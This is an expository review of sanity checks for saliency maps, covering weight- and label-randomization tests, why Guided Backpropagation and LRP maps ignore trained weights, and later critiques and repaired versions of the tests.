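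The other two measures compare visual structure. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of the two maps within small windows, here five pixels wide. The last measure uses histograms of gradients, where "gradient" means a change of brightness across the map, not the derivative of a logit. It divides each map into cells of 16 by 16 pixels, records how much brightness changes in each direction within a cell, and correlates the resulting histograms. Adebayo and colleagues used these two measures only on ImageNet, because they suit natural photographs better than digits on a blank background.

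To find out how unrelated maps would score, they compared real maps of 50 ImageNet images with random noise. All four measures came out within 0.005 of zero for the plain gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. Unrelated maps therefore don't get high scores, although critics later raised other objections to the measures.

### Which maps changed

The plain gradient passed. Its maps changed as the cascade randomized the network's layers from the top down, and on Inception v3 their signed rank correlation with the original maps fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

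Adebayo and colleagues also count Grad-CAM as sensitive to the weights, and its maps did change. But its SSIM scores on Inception v3 stayed near the top of the range, close to those of the two methods that failed. Grad-CAM would have appeared to fail too if judged by SSIM alone, so its pass is less clear-cut than the gradient's.

Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Adebayo and colleagues report that neither method's maps changed on any network or dataset, however far the cascade went. Randomizing any single layer also left the maps almost unchanged. In a medical example, they took a network that estimates children's ages from bone X-rays, computed a Guided Backpropagation map for one X-ray, then randomized all the weights and computed it again. The two maps were virtually indistinguishable, so a doctor would learn nothing from the first one about how the trained network arrived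 at its estimate.

Part of this result came from a programming error. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, got different Guided Backpropagation maps and confirmed a bug in the 2018 code. The bug had kept the maps of both failing methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, unchanged when the early layers were randomized. A conference reviewer of the paper by Adebayo and colleagues had already asked whether the Guided Backpropagation code was correct. The reviewer also noticed that the two methods' maps matched pixel for pixel. They should have differed, because Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map, which was zero in some corners of the image.

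Guided Backpropagation's failure doesn't depend on the bug. Sixt and colleagues reran the cascade with other software on 200 ImageNet images, and the Guided Backpropagation maps still didn't change when they randomized the last layer of VGG-16. They also tested methods that the 2018 paper had left out or barely covered. Several modified-backpropagation methods, including DeconvNet and layer-wise relevance propagation with the z⁺ rule, kept an SSIM close to 1 even after the randomization had reached the convolutional layers. DeepLIFT was the only modified-backpropagation method that passed. So the claim that Guided Backpropagation maps ignore the later layers, which decide the class, has held up, but "no change regardless of the weights" is too strong.

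### Integrated Gradients and gradient times input

These two methods gave mixed results. In the paper's main example, a photo of a junco (a small North American bird), the bird's shape is still visible in both maps after several blocks of Inception v3 are randomized. The absolute rank correlation, SSIM and the histograms of gradients all reflect this resemblance to the original maps. But the signed rank correlation drops to about zero almost immediately, and on Inception v3 its curve coincides with that of the plain gradient, which passed.

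Randomization reshuffles the positive and negative scores inside the bird, but the map still shows the bird's outline. The outline remains because both methods multiply by the image, or by its difference from a baseline. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, repeated the cascade for Integrated Gradients on an Inception network and found the same pattern. The rank correlation was close to zero after the first randomized layer and stayed there.

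Whether this counts as passing depends on how someone reads the map. A user who wants to know which parts of the bird counted for or against the class will get unrelated answers from the trained and random networks, which is the correct result. But many programs show only the size of each score, as a heat map. Their users would see a bird in both cases and might well take the random network's map for a good explanation. Adebayo and colleagues describe a gap between visual impression and numerical ranking, and list neither method as a failure.

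### Training on shuffled labels

The label randomization test compares two fully trained networks, rather than comparing a trained network with one whose weights are random. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 3 might be labeled 7, and trained a new network until it predicted the shuffled labels for more than 95% of those images. Since the labels had nothing to do with the pictures, the network could only do this by memorizing them. On new images, it did no better than guessing, or about 10% accuracy for ten classes.

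They then computed maps for the same test images with this network and with one trained on the true labels. Medical scans illustrate their reasoning. If a network was trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses, and its maps looked just like those of a properly trained network, the maps could not be showing how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

The experiment covered only the small networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Plain gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and Grad-CAM maps broke up into disconnected pieces. Guided Backpropagation maps changed visibly this time, but for a handwritten 0 they still gave positive scores to most of the digit, which a viewer could easily accept as sensible. In the maps from Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, many scores changed sign, but the digit remained clearly visible. This effect was strongest on MNIST, where background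 pixels are exactly zero and so always score zero after multiplication by the input.

This test is weaker evidence than the weight test. One of the reviewers pointed out that a network has to distinguish an image from the others to memorize it, and the strokes that identify a digit may also identify a particular picture of it. If so, a faithful map could highlight the same strokes in both networks. The reviewer and Adebayo and colleagues still expected some difference, but unlike a similar map after weight randomization, a similar map after label shuffling doesn't prove that a method has failed. There is also no ImageNet version of the experiment to show whether the results hold for large photographs.

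### The comparison with an edge detector

Edge detection is a standard way to mark sharp changes in brightness in an image. The detector in the paper, which a reviewer identified as the Sobel detector, estimates how fast brightness changes horizontally and vertically around each pixel and combines the two estimates into one number. It uses no training and no classifier.

Adebayo and colleagues compared attribution maps for photographs of a junco, some corn and a terrier with the output of an edge detector. Some of the maps looked strikingly similar to it. By SSIM, the closest matches came from Guided Backpropagation and its variants, which had also reacted least to the randomization. The researchers also removed everything except the edges from the photographs and recomputed the maps. For Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, the new maps looked much like the old ones.

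The comparison shows that a picture can be plausible as an explanation without being faithful to any network. The outline of a bird includes its beak, eye and wing, which all seem like good reasons to classify the image as a bird.

The resemblance to an edge detector's output is much weaker as evidence against a particular method. Reviewers of the paper by Adebayo and colleagues pointed out that neural networks do process edges, so a faithful map may contain many of them. One added that the resemblance was only partial, and that many of the highlighted parts of the bird were not edges. A map full of edges could come from a method that ignores the network or from a network that relies on edges, and looking at the map can't show which. Randomizing the network's weights can help distinguish the two, because an edge detector's output would stay the same.

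### Some methods failed, not all

Adebayo and colleagues found that the plain gradient and Grad-CAM pass the tests, while Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM fail. For the other methods they tested, the map's appearance and its ranking of pixels give different results. Methods that fail can't support tasks, such as debugging, that depend on the trained model or on how its training data relate to the labels. They could still reveal something about the network's architecture, which stays the same when the weights change. Adebayo and colleagues describe the paper as a step toward better evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods".

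Later papers often credit the 2018 paper with broader findings than it reported. Kokhlikyan and colleagues write that it showed most gradient-based methods to be edge detectors that don't respond to randomization, and that it called gradient-based methods inadequate for explaining models. But the plain gradient, which the others build on, is one of the two methods that passed. The 2018 paper did not test deconvolution, though Sarpong and Commey credit it with showing that deconvolution fails.

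Some of the confusion may go back to an earlier paper by four of the same researchers, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018). It made the broad claim that random and trained networks give similar explanations, both visually and quantitatively. Similarity was measured by rank correlation, averaged over 200 images per dataset. For the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, the correlation fell at first and then stayed very steady through the middle blocks of Inception v3. The later paper, which replaced this one, added the other measures and found the more mixed result.

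Later studies in other settings have also found that some methods fail the weight test and others pass. Li and Kalpathy-Cramer (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, tested eight methods on two medical datasets. Five failed the weight test on one dataset and only two on the other. All eight failed at least one of the study's criteria, but those criteria also covered properties such as repeatability, so this isn't evidence that every method ignores the weights.

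The outcome can also depend on the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) applied the test to networks that find and label objects in a scene. They inspected maps for 15 detections and scored how clearly each method reacted to random weights. Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients both scored 7 on the detector EfficientDet-D0, but Guided Backpropagation scored 1 on Faster R-CNN, where Integrated Gradients scored 5. Guided Backpropagation's maps for EfficientDet-D0 were noisy. Padmanabhan and colleagues attributed this to the detector's lack of ReLUs, without which the method works like the plain gradient.

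A standard vision transformer has no ReLUs either, so we can't assume that the best-known failure of 2018 applies to it. The passes may not apply either, because the original study tested only convolutional and fully connected networks. Padmanabhan and colleagues recommend running the test for each combination of model and method. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) ran it on HiT, a variant of the vision transformer designed to show how much each patch contributes. HiT's maps changed greatly as the cascading randomization moved from the deepest layers to the shallowest. Their similarity to the original maps was low even by absolute rank correlation, which makes the test harder to pass because changes of sign don't lower it.

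## Why some maps stay the same when the weights are randomized

Randomizing the weights destroys a network's predictions, so a map that stays the same must get its content from something other than the learned weights, usually the input image. The image can enter a map through multiplication by the input, through the small filters of a convolutional network, or through backward rules that discard negative signals. Some backward rules also average out the top layers' contribution. These four mechanisms affect different methods, and more than one can affect the same map.

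### Multiplying by the input

In gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, randomizing the weights changes the gradient but not the image that multiplies it.

Take an image of four pixels, x = (0, 0, 5, 5), with a black background and a bright object. Suppose two unrelated random networks have these gradients:

u = (0.3, −1.2, 0.8, −0.5)

v = (−0.9, 0.4, −0.2, 1.1)

Multiplying each by x gives the maps (0, 0, 4, −2.5) and (0, 0, −1, 5.5). The maps disagree about the object, since the third pixel has the largest absolute value in the first map and the fourth has the largest in the second. But the two background pixels tie for last place in both. The ranks by absolute value are (1.5, 1.5, 4, 3) and (1.5, 1.5, 3, 4), and their correlation is about 0.78. The rank correlation of the signed values is −1, because each object pixel counts for the class in one map and against it in the other.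 Without the background pixels, the rank correlation of the absolute values would also be −1, so all of the apparent agreement comes from the background.

The effect is stronger in a large image with a mostly black background. If a fraction p of the pixels score zero in both maps and the remaining scores are unrelated, the absolute rank correlation is about

ρ = 3p / (3p + (1 − p)²)

This gives 0.86 when half the pixels are zero and 0.98 when 80% are. In *A Note about*, a reply to the first paper by Adebayo and colleagues, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) note that nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST digit are black, so those pixels score zero with a black baseline.

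Sundararajan and Taly, who co-invented Integrated Gradients, then left out the black pixels and repeated the comparison on 50 digits. The absolute correlation dropped to about 0.4 as soon as they randomized the output layer, and stayed there. Some correlation remained because both maps still multiply by the input x, so bright pixels tend to get larger scores than dim ones in both. Multiplying the digits by random vectors, without a network, gave an average absolute correlation of 0.424. When they kept the signs of the scores, the correlation fell to zero even with the black pixels included.

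Photographs have few pixels that exactly equal the baseline, so the shared brightness is probably the main reason the junco stayed visible in the ImageNet maps. Adebayo and colleagues also multiplied a fixed input by random vectors and found that the input's structure dominated the result.

In a linear model, f(x) = w · x, the effect is exact. The gradient is w at every point on the path from the baseline x′ to the image, so its average is w and

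IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · wᵢ

Adebayo and colleagues mistakenly print half this value, which would make the scores add up to only half the change in output and violate completeness. The error doesn't affect their conclusion that, with random weights, the gradient map is white noise and the Integrated Gradients map is a noisy version of the image.

### Small filters and edges

The plain gradient isn't multiplied by the image, but its maps can still resemble the output of an edge detector. Adebayo and colleagues explain this with a very small convolutional network. It slides one 3 × 3 filter w over a grayscale image x, applies a ReLU, and adds up the results:

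h(i, j) = Σ w(k, l) · x(i + k, j + l)

S = Σ ReLU(h(i, j))

Here k and l run from −1 to 1. Each pixel away from the border affects nine filter outputs. Pixel (i, j) affects the one at (i − k, j − l) with weight w(k, l). The ReLU has a slope of 1 where the filter output is positive and 0 where it is negative. If a is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, the gradient is

∂S/∂x(i, j) = Σ w(k, l) · a(i − k, j − l)

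The score depends only on the filter and on which of the nine nearby outputs are positive. The formula doesn't include the pixel's own brightness. In an evenly lit region, either all nine outputs are positive or none are, so every pixel gets the same score. At an edge, the set of positive outputs can change, which changes the scores.

A one-dimensional example applies the filter (−1, 0.5, 1) to a row of pixels whose brightness drops from 5 to 1 and is constant on each side of the drop.

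| Brightness | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Filter output | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | −1.5 | −3.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gradient | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Both flat regions score 0.5, though one is five times as bright as the other, and only the four pixels around the edge between them stand out. A different random filter would produce different scores, but the edge pixels would still be the ones that stand out.

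This doesn't hold for every filter and every edge. If all the weights and pixel values are positive, every output is positive and the map is flat. The filter above also misses the reverse edge, from 1 up to 5, because its outputs stay positive there. But a layer with many filters will usually include some that switch on or off at a given edge.

The derivation explains why gradient maps can look like edge maps, but not why a method would fail the weight test. Adebayo and colleagues only suggest that something similar may happen in deeper networks, and the plain gradient passed their test on Inception v3. The small network in the derivation sums all its filter outputs with equal weight, but a real network multiplies them by further positive and negative weights, so neighboring pixels in a flat region no longer get equal scores.

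### Recovering the image

Nie and colleagues analyzed a network with one layer of N filters, a ReLU, and a fully connected layer that computes the logits. They showed that when every weight is drawn independently from a bell curve centered on zero, the true gradient is close to pure noise, while Guided Backpropagation approximately reproduces the photograph.

For a small image patch y with p pixel values, both methods send back a weighted sum of the filters that the patch activated. The weights are the second-layer weights V, which connect the filter outputs to the chosen class. The gradient uses these weights unchanged, while Guided Backpropagation first sets the negative ones to zero, a step that Nie and colleagues call the backward ReLU.

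Suppose the patch y = (1, 0) activates two filters, (1, 1) and (1, −1), with second-layer weights of 0.5 and −0.5. The gradient is

0.5 · (1, 1) − 0.5 · (1, −1) = (0, 1)

which is at right angles to the patch. Guided Backpropagation drops the second term and returns (0.5, 0.5), which is closer to the patch's direction. If both weights had been 0.5, the sum would have been (1, 0), the patch itself.

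With many filters, these differences average out. The active filters all point to the same side as y. Their components at right angles to y are as often positive as negative, so they cancel, while their components along y are all positive and add up. If c is the standard deviation of the weights, one filter's expected contribution under Guided Backpropagation is

E[ReLU(V)] · E[w · active] = (c/√(2π)) · (c/√(2π)) · y/‖y‖

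where "active" is 1 if the patch activates the filter and 0 if not, and ‖y‖ is the length of y. Each patch therefore gets back a scaled copy of itself, and the overlapping copies add up to a picture. The class makes no difference, because the positive weights have the same average for every class. In the true gradient, the first factor is E[V] = 0, so the copy disappears and random fluctuations remain.

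Dividing by ‖y‖ makes dim patches as strong as bright ones, so the copy is exact only if all patches have the same length. Nie and colleagues assume equal lengths when they prove that the map approximates the image.

The number of filters needed for an error of ε grows roughly as

N ≈ p/ε²

A 3 × 3 filter on a color image has p = 27. Nie and colleagues estimate that at most on the order of a thousand such filters are needed to bring the error below 0.1. In practice, 256 filters of 7 × 7 pixels were enough to produce a recognizable image of a cat. In a fully connected layer, each unit has a weight for every pixel value, so p is 150,528 for a standard photograph, and the same formula gives about 15 million units. With 4,096 units, Guided Backpropagation produced only noise. On a smaller image of 64 × 64 pixels, 70,000 units still gave a worse picture than a convolutional layer with 64 filters.

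DeconvNet applies the backward ReLU but doesn't check which filters the patch activated. It sums filters pointing in all directions, and they cancel, so in this network its map is also noise. Adding max-pooling restores the image because the recorded maxima mostly belong to active filters, so they substitute imperfectly for the missing check. Nie and colleagues think this imperfection may explain the odd textures in DeconvNet maps.

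Adding more layers changes the maps little. The signal passed back to the first layer still looks like independent random numbers centered on zero, and in a fully random VGG-16 both methods reproduced the photograph in fine detail. Training changes the maps more, because trained filters no longer point in all directions. Filters in the first layer respond mostly to edges, so flat patches activate few of them and drop out of the map. The later convolutional layers remove more of the background, leaving a partial copy of the photograph, often the outline of the object.

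Nie and colleagues tested which layers shape this copy by loading VGG-16's trained weights up to a certain layer and leaving the rest random. Each additional block of trained convolutional layers removed more background from the Guided Backpropagation map. Loading trained weights into the fully connected layers at the top, which the cascade randomizes first, made almost no difference.

They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, but the Guided Backpropagation and DeconvNet maps stayed almost the same, as expected if they are copies of the photograph, which had hardly changed.

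### Collapse to one direction

The z⁺ rule of layer-wise relevance propagation fails for a different reason. It divides each neuron's relevance among its inputs in fractions that are never negative and add up to one. If the matrix Z holds these fractions for one layer, with a column for each neuron, the map for a network of n layers is

R = Z₁ Z₂ ⋯ Zₙ · r

Here r contains the logit of the chosen class and zeros for the other classes. Choosing another class changes r, and randomizing the top layer changes Zₙ as well. But both changes pass through all the matrices further down before they reach the pixels.

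Suppose every layer has two neurons and the same matrix, with columns (0.7, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6). Relevance that starts at the first neuron then arrives one layer down as (0.7, 0.3), and relevance that starts at the second as (0.4, 0.6). Multiplying the matrix by itself shows what happens over more layers:

| Layers | Starting at the first neuron | Starting at the second neuron | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
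| 1 | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.3 |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) | 0.09 |
| 3 | (0.583, 0.417) | (0.556, 0.444) | 0.027 |

Each layer multiplies the gap by 0.3. After ten layers it is about 0.000006, and the map is practically the same whichever neuron the relevance started from.

This happens because each column of the longer product is an average of the shorter product's columns and so lies between them, which means the columns can only move closer together. Sixt and colleagues proved that a product of different non-negative matrices also approaches a rank-one matrix, whose columns are all multiples of a single vector c. The proof requires the matrices to converge to a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are at right angles. Multiplying a rank-one matrix by any vector r gives a multiple of c, so the top layers can only rescale the map or flip its sign. Programs usually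 normalize a map before displaying it, which removes the differences in scale.

The vector c still differs between photographs because the fractions in each Z depend on the activations. A collapsed map therefore depends on the image and the early layers.

The theorem describes an infinitely long chain, but VGG-16 has only 16 layers with weights. Sixt and colleagues simulated random non-negative matrices of similar sizes and found that the columns converged exponentially fast, becoming identical up to rounding error after seven multiplications. Convolutions slow this convergence. With 1 × 1 filters, the collapse happens separately at each position because relevance doesn't move between positions. Overlapping 3 × 3 filters spread relevance across positions, so the collapse gradually becomes global.

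To measure this in trained networks, they introduced a metric called cosine similarity convergence. They replaced the relevance at one layer with two random vectors, sent both backward under the same rule, and compared the results a and b at each lower layer:

cos(a, b) = a · b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

A value of 1 means that the two point in the same direction, so the choice of starting vector affects only the scale. The tests used VGG-16 and ResNet-50, with 200 ImageNet images and five random vectors per image. Nearly all the modified-backpropagation methods reached at least 0.99. The exceptions were DeepLIFT and the basic LRP rule, which amounts to gradient times input. A version of LRP that gives a large weight to negative contributions converged less on VGG-16, but its maps were noisier.

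The collapse also makes maps insensitive to the class. Sixt and colleagues compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random one. The SSIM between the two was very close to 1 for the collapsing methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. For one photograph, they used the z⁺ rule on VGG-16 to make one map for "Persian cat" and another for "King Charles spaniel". They scaled both maps to between 0 and 1 and reported an L1 difference (based on absolute differences between pixels) of 0.000371.

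The proof covers only rules whose matrices are non-negative. It doesn't cover Guided Backpropagation, because that method's backward ReLU depends on the incoming signal, so the backward pass isn't multiplication by a fixed matrix. Sixt and colleagues rely on the image-recovery analysis for that method. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) also found that maps from Guided Backpropagation, DeconvNet, deep Taylor decomposition and several related methods ignore the higher layers of VGG-16. It cites the rank-one proof as the explanation for the whole group, although the proof doesn't cover every method in it.

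### Why DeepLIFT escapes, and what mixed rules repair

The version of DeepLIFT in these tests tracks positive and negative relevance separately, but at each layer, negative weights turn some of each into the other. The combined chain then contains negative numbers, so its columns don't have to move closer together.

Sixt and colleagues tested this explanation by removing the mixing from DeepLIFT, the only modified-backpropagation method that had passed the randomization test. Positive relevance then flowed only through positive weights, and negative relevance only through negative ones. Each chain should then collapse, since the product of two matrices without positive entries has no negative entries. This single change did make DeepLIFT collapse and fail the test, which is good evidence for their explanation.

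Mixing LRP rules, with the basic rule in the fully connected layers and the z⁺ rule in the convolutional ones, only partly solves the problem. On VGG-16, the resulting maps respond to the class and to random weights, but only coarsely. *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Sixt and Landgraf, 2022) explains that the z⁺ rule still produces a fixed pattern through the convolutional layers. The layers above can make parts of this pattern stronger or weaker. If the last feature maps have 8 × 8 positions, those layers can adjust the pattern only on an 8 × 8 grid, and the details within each cell stay the same.

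The mixture helps less on ResNet-50. The network's final averaging step sends the same signal back to every position, and on a 7 × 7 grid a few 3 × 3 filters are enough to spread relevance over most of the image. Sixt and colleagues found that the global collapse remained. Another variant, the γ-rule, favors positive contributions by an adjustable amount and approaches the z⁺ rule as that amount grows.

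Sixt and Landgraf also examined deep Taylor decomposition, the theory behind the z⁺ rule, which supporters of LRP had cited as a reason to trust LRP. The theory requires each root point to lie in the same linear region as the input, where the network acts as a single linear function. In a small random network, every rule they tested produced some roots outside that region. They also proved that if the roots can depend on the input, the theory can justify any map. Deriving a rule from deep Taylor decomposition therefore does not prevent the collapse.

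The argument needs only non-negative matrices, so it also raises doubts about attention rollout. *Decision-Aware Attention Propagation for Vision Transformer Explainability* (2026) describes this method as multiplying a transformer's attention matrices across layers.

### A single explanation for both failures

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) argue in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* that image recovery also explains the z⁺ rule's behavior. Both Guided Backpropagation and the z⁺ rule delete terms that would pull the backward signal away from the layer's activations. The remaining signal aligns more closely with those activations, which also improves alignment at the next layer down. The paper's proof for random weights covers both methods and requires only that the weight vectors have no preferred direction, so the weights need not be normally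 distributed.

They tested this last point by randomizing VGG-16's weights in three ways. Drawing the weights from a bell curve or evenly around a ring favors no direction, and both methods gave maps that matched the photograph about equally well. Drawing each weight evenly from −1 to 1 favors some directions, and the maps matched much less well, as they had predicted.

Zheng and colleagues also dispute the claim that collapsed maps are unaffected by any change to the top layers. When they deleted most of the weights in VGG-16 instead of randomizing them, the maps lost much of their content. This limits the rank-one result more than it refutes it, since deleting most of a matrix can produce the empty or non-overlapping columns that the theorem excludes. The experiment shows that these maps can change when the weights are damaged, even though randomizing the weights leaves the maps' alignment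 with the photograph intact.

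## Objections to the randomization tests, and repaired versions

Most critics of the weight randomization test accept that an explanation should depend on the network's weights, but they dispute what it proves when a map stays similar after randomization. A map can stay similar because the researcher discarded part of it before the comparison, because the picture contains only one object that any network could respond to, or because the randomized network still does much of what it did before. A map can also change just because it is noisy.

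### Signs, scaling and the input multiplier

Sundararajan and Taly got a rank correlation of zero for Integrated Gradients once they kept the signs, and they argue that signs matter just as much in the pictures. When they drew positive and negative scores separately, the trained network's maps highlighted whole strokes of a digit. After randomization, parts of an 8 switched from positive to negative, and the highlighted pieces no longer connected.

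Rescaling the maps can also remove information. Integrated Gradients scores sum to the difference between the logit at the input and at the baseline, a property called completeness. Randomization shrank this difference, so the sum approached zero. Stretching every map to the same range before displaying it hides that drop. Sundararajan and Taly tested only Integrated Gradients on MNIST, and they claim to have rebutted the case against this method, not to have shown that attribution methods are trustworthy.

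Kokhlikyan and colleagues instead propose dropping the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ and keeping only the averaged gradient. On an Inception network, these "local" maps looked random from the third randomized layer onward, while the ordinary maps still showed the image. The local maps' SSIM was about half that of the ordinary maps. The rank correlation was near zero for both, so a researcher who used only that measure would have missed the problem. Without the multiplier, however, the scores no longer satisfy completeness.

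The problem may be specific to images. Kokhlikyan and colleagues repeated the test on a language model that classifies the sentiment of sentences, and the attributions from both versions of Integrated Gradients changed. A word's score is a sum over the many entries of its vector, and they suggest that positive and negative terms cancel, which erases the multiplier's pattern.

These results show that Integrated Gradients does not ignore the weights. The same defense does not apply to Guided Backpropagation, which does not multiply by the input and fails the tests for other reasons.

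### When one object fills the picture

An MNIST image contains only a digit. A random network may respond to the digit, as a trained one does, so a faithful method could highlight it for both. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that similar maps then can't be used to judge the method. They suspect ImageNet has the same problem, because many of its photographs show one centered object.

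Yona and Greenfeld put the argument in causal terms. The task determines both what the trained network learns and which images the researcher uses, and the network and image together produce the map. The task therefore influences the map through both the network and the images, and a researcher who wants the effect of the network alone has to separate the two. To do this, Yona and Greenfeld compare trained and random networks within each task, then average the differences over several tasks, including artificial ones.

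"Confounding", their word for the problem, is a little too strong. The researcher decides when to swap the network and uses the same image both times, so the task can't create a false difference or hide a real one on that image. But the task can make the difference small, so a null result on MNIST may not carry over to other tasks, which is enough to support their practical point.

Their experiments use tasks for which the right answer is known:

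- They deleted half of the digit in a random half of the MNIST images and trained a network to detect the deletion. On intact digits, its Guided Backpropagation maps clearly differed from those of a random network.
- They added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to MNIST images. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the addition, both with 99% accuracy. Each network's maps highlighted the object that determined its answer.
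- They placed two small ImageNet pictures together, one from a group of five classes that included espresso and one from a group that included baboon. The label always came from the first group. A ResNet-18 fine-tuned on these pairs reached about 77% accuracy, and its maps highlighted the espresso but not the baboon. Maps from a random network, and from the same ResNet before fine-tuning, highlighted both.

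The Guided Backpropagation and plain gradient maps both changed in these experiments. The evidence is example maps without similarity scores, but the contrast between espresso and baboon is hard to dismiss. It shows that Guided Backpropagation depends at least partly on the weights.

Yona and Greenfeld's result doesn't show that Guided Backpropagation responds to the layers that choose the class, because the networks they compared could differ at every layer. Nie and colleagues had already found that trained convolutional filters shape Guided Backpropagation maps. A network that learns to disregard baboons may simply acquire filters that respond to them less. The single-object problem also can't explain why Guided Backpropagation highlighted almost the same pixels for "tiger cat" as for "boxer" in a photograph of a cat and a dog. Both maps came from the same network and image, and the evidence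 for the two classes lay in different places.

### Noise lowers the similarity scores

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to the measures themselves. Within one window of two maps A and B, the SSIM is

SSIM = (2μ_Aμ_B + C₁)/(μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) · (2σ_AB + C₂)/(σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

Here μ is a map's average score in the window, σ² its variance, σ_AB the covariance of the two maps, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants. If the averages and variances are fixed and the covariance isn't negative, the SSIM is lowest when the covariance is zero. Independent random noise has zero covariance, so it gets the best possible result on the test. Binder and colleagues prove the same for rank correlation, and show that using a squared difference between the maps instead doesn't help.

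For example, suppose a map consists of a fixed pattern with variance 1 plus noise with variance 2, and that randomization replaces the noise but leaves the pattern unchanged. The maps before and after randomization each have a variance of 3, and their covariance is 1. If their means are equal and SSIM's constants are negligible, the SSIM is 2/(3 + 3), or about 0.33. Without the noise it would be 1. The noise makes the method look far more sensitive to the weights, even though the pattern doesn't depend on them in either case.

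Gradients in deep ReLU networks statistically resemble noise, so a lower similarity score for the plain gradient than for another method doesn't show that the gradient explains the network better. A low score still shows that the gradient's map changed.

### Trained features survive under random layers

Cascading randomization starts at the top, so the lower layers keep their trained weights at first. Binder and colleagues argue that a faithful map should therefore change only partly at this stage. If the trained lower layers don't respond to a pixel, the layers above can't either, so the pixel's score should be low both before and after the upper layers are randomized.

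They illustrated this on VGG-16 by keeping the trained weights up to an intermediate layer and randomizing the rest five times. The relevance propagation maps, which used a mixture of rules, kept much of their structure. Each time, they still highlighted the outline of a fish, a golf ball and a flagstick, and marked grass and the surface of a lake as unimportant.

Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose a neuron receives strong inputs that are all at least K times as large as its weak ones, and its weights are random with an average of zero. When the strong inputs' total contribution is positive, the probability that the weak inputs' total exceeds it is at most

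P = 1/2 − (1/π) · arctan(K · √(n_strong/n_weak))

where n is the number of inputs in each group. With K = 10 and equal numbers, this is about 3%. With nine times as many weak inputs it is about 9%. The regions that activated the trained features most strongly will usually still dominate the output, even though the output no longer means anything.

Skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged, preserve still more. When Binder and colleagues randomized a single layer of a ResNet-34, the logits before and after were clearly correlated. For one layer near the top, the part of the relevance map that passed through the skip connection hardly changed, and it dominated the total. The residual stream of a vision transformer has the same effect, so randomizing one step leaves in place everything that earlier steps added. Before counting an unchanged map against an attribution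 method, a researcher should check that the logits changed.

The argument is weaker for signed scores, however, because random upper layers can turn evidence for a class into evidence against it. These scores should change even where the important regions stay the same. Binder and colleagues agree that the mismatch is worst when researchers compare absolute values.

### The conflict with occlusion tests

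Binder and colleagues began by comparing the randomization test with a test of how much the highest-scoring regions affect a network's prediction. On three convolutional networks and 1,000 ImageNet images, they replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions of each image, one after another, with blurred copies and recorded how far the class probability fell. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of relevance propagation beat the plain gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients by a wide margin. The randomization test ranked the methods in roughly the reverse order.

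Several of these researchers also helped develop relevance propagation. They acknowledge that blurring produces somewhat implausible images and that replacing regions in other ways would give different numbers. The result is still informative, because discarding every method that did poorly under randomization would mean discarding some of the best at finding regions that matter to the prediction.

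The collapse result still holds, however. Sixt and colleagues also found the collapse in trained networks without randomizing any weights, so surviving activations can't explain it. Noise can't explain it either, because noise would have made the maps less alike.

The findings are compatible. A map that outlines the object can do well when someone blurs the highest-scoring regions, because destroying the object usually lowers the class probability. The same map can be useless for explaining why the network chose "Persian cat" over "King Charles spaniel". Changing the class or the top layers reveals this defect, but hiding the evidence for a single class doesn't.

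### Smooth and Efficient randomization tests

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to repair the test, which they call the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT). Both of their versions avoid using networks with random layers on top of trained ones.

Smooth MPRT reduces the influence of noise:

1. Make 50 copies of the image, each with fresh random noise.
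2. Compute a map for every copy with the trained network and average the maps.
3. Randomize the lowest layer, compute maps for the same copies, and average them too.
4. Compare the two averages by SSIM, then randomize the next layer up and repeat.

On VGG-16 and ResNet-18, averaging greatly increased the SSIM of gradient-based methods but barely affected Guided Backpropagation or the z⁺ rule. This confirms that noise had made the gradient-based methods look more sensitive to randomization than they were. However, the largest gap between methods shrank only slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18.

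The order of randomization made a more visible difference. In both orders, accuracy fell to chance as soon as Hedström and colleagues randomized a single layer. But the maps changed faster when they randomized the layers from the bottom up. This included the maps from Guided Backpropagation and the z⁺ rule, which had seemed almost unaffected by top-down randomization. The researchers take this as a reason to prefer the bottom-up order.

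We would also expect this from the collapse result. Collapsed maps depend on the image and the lower layers, so randomizing the lower layers changes them at once. Starting at the bottom therefore avoids one source of false failures but hides the defect that Sixt and colleagues found. The two orders test different things, and a method meant to explain why the model chose a class also needs to respond to changes in the top layers.

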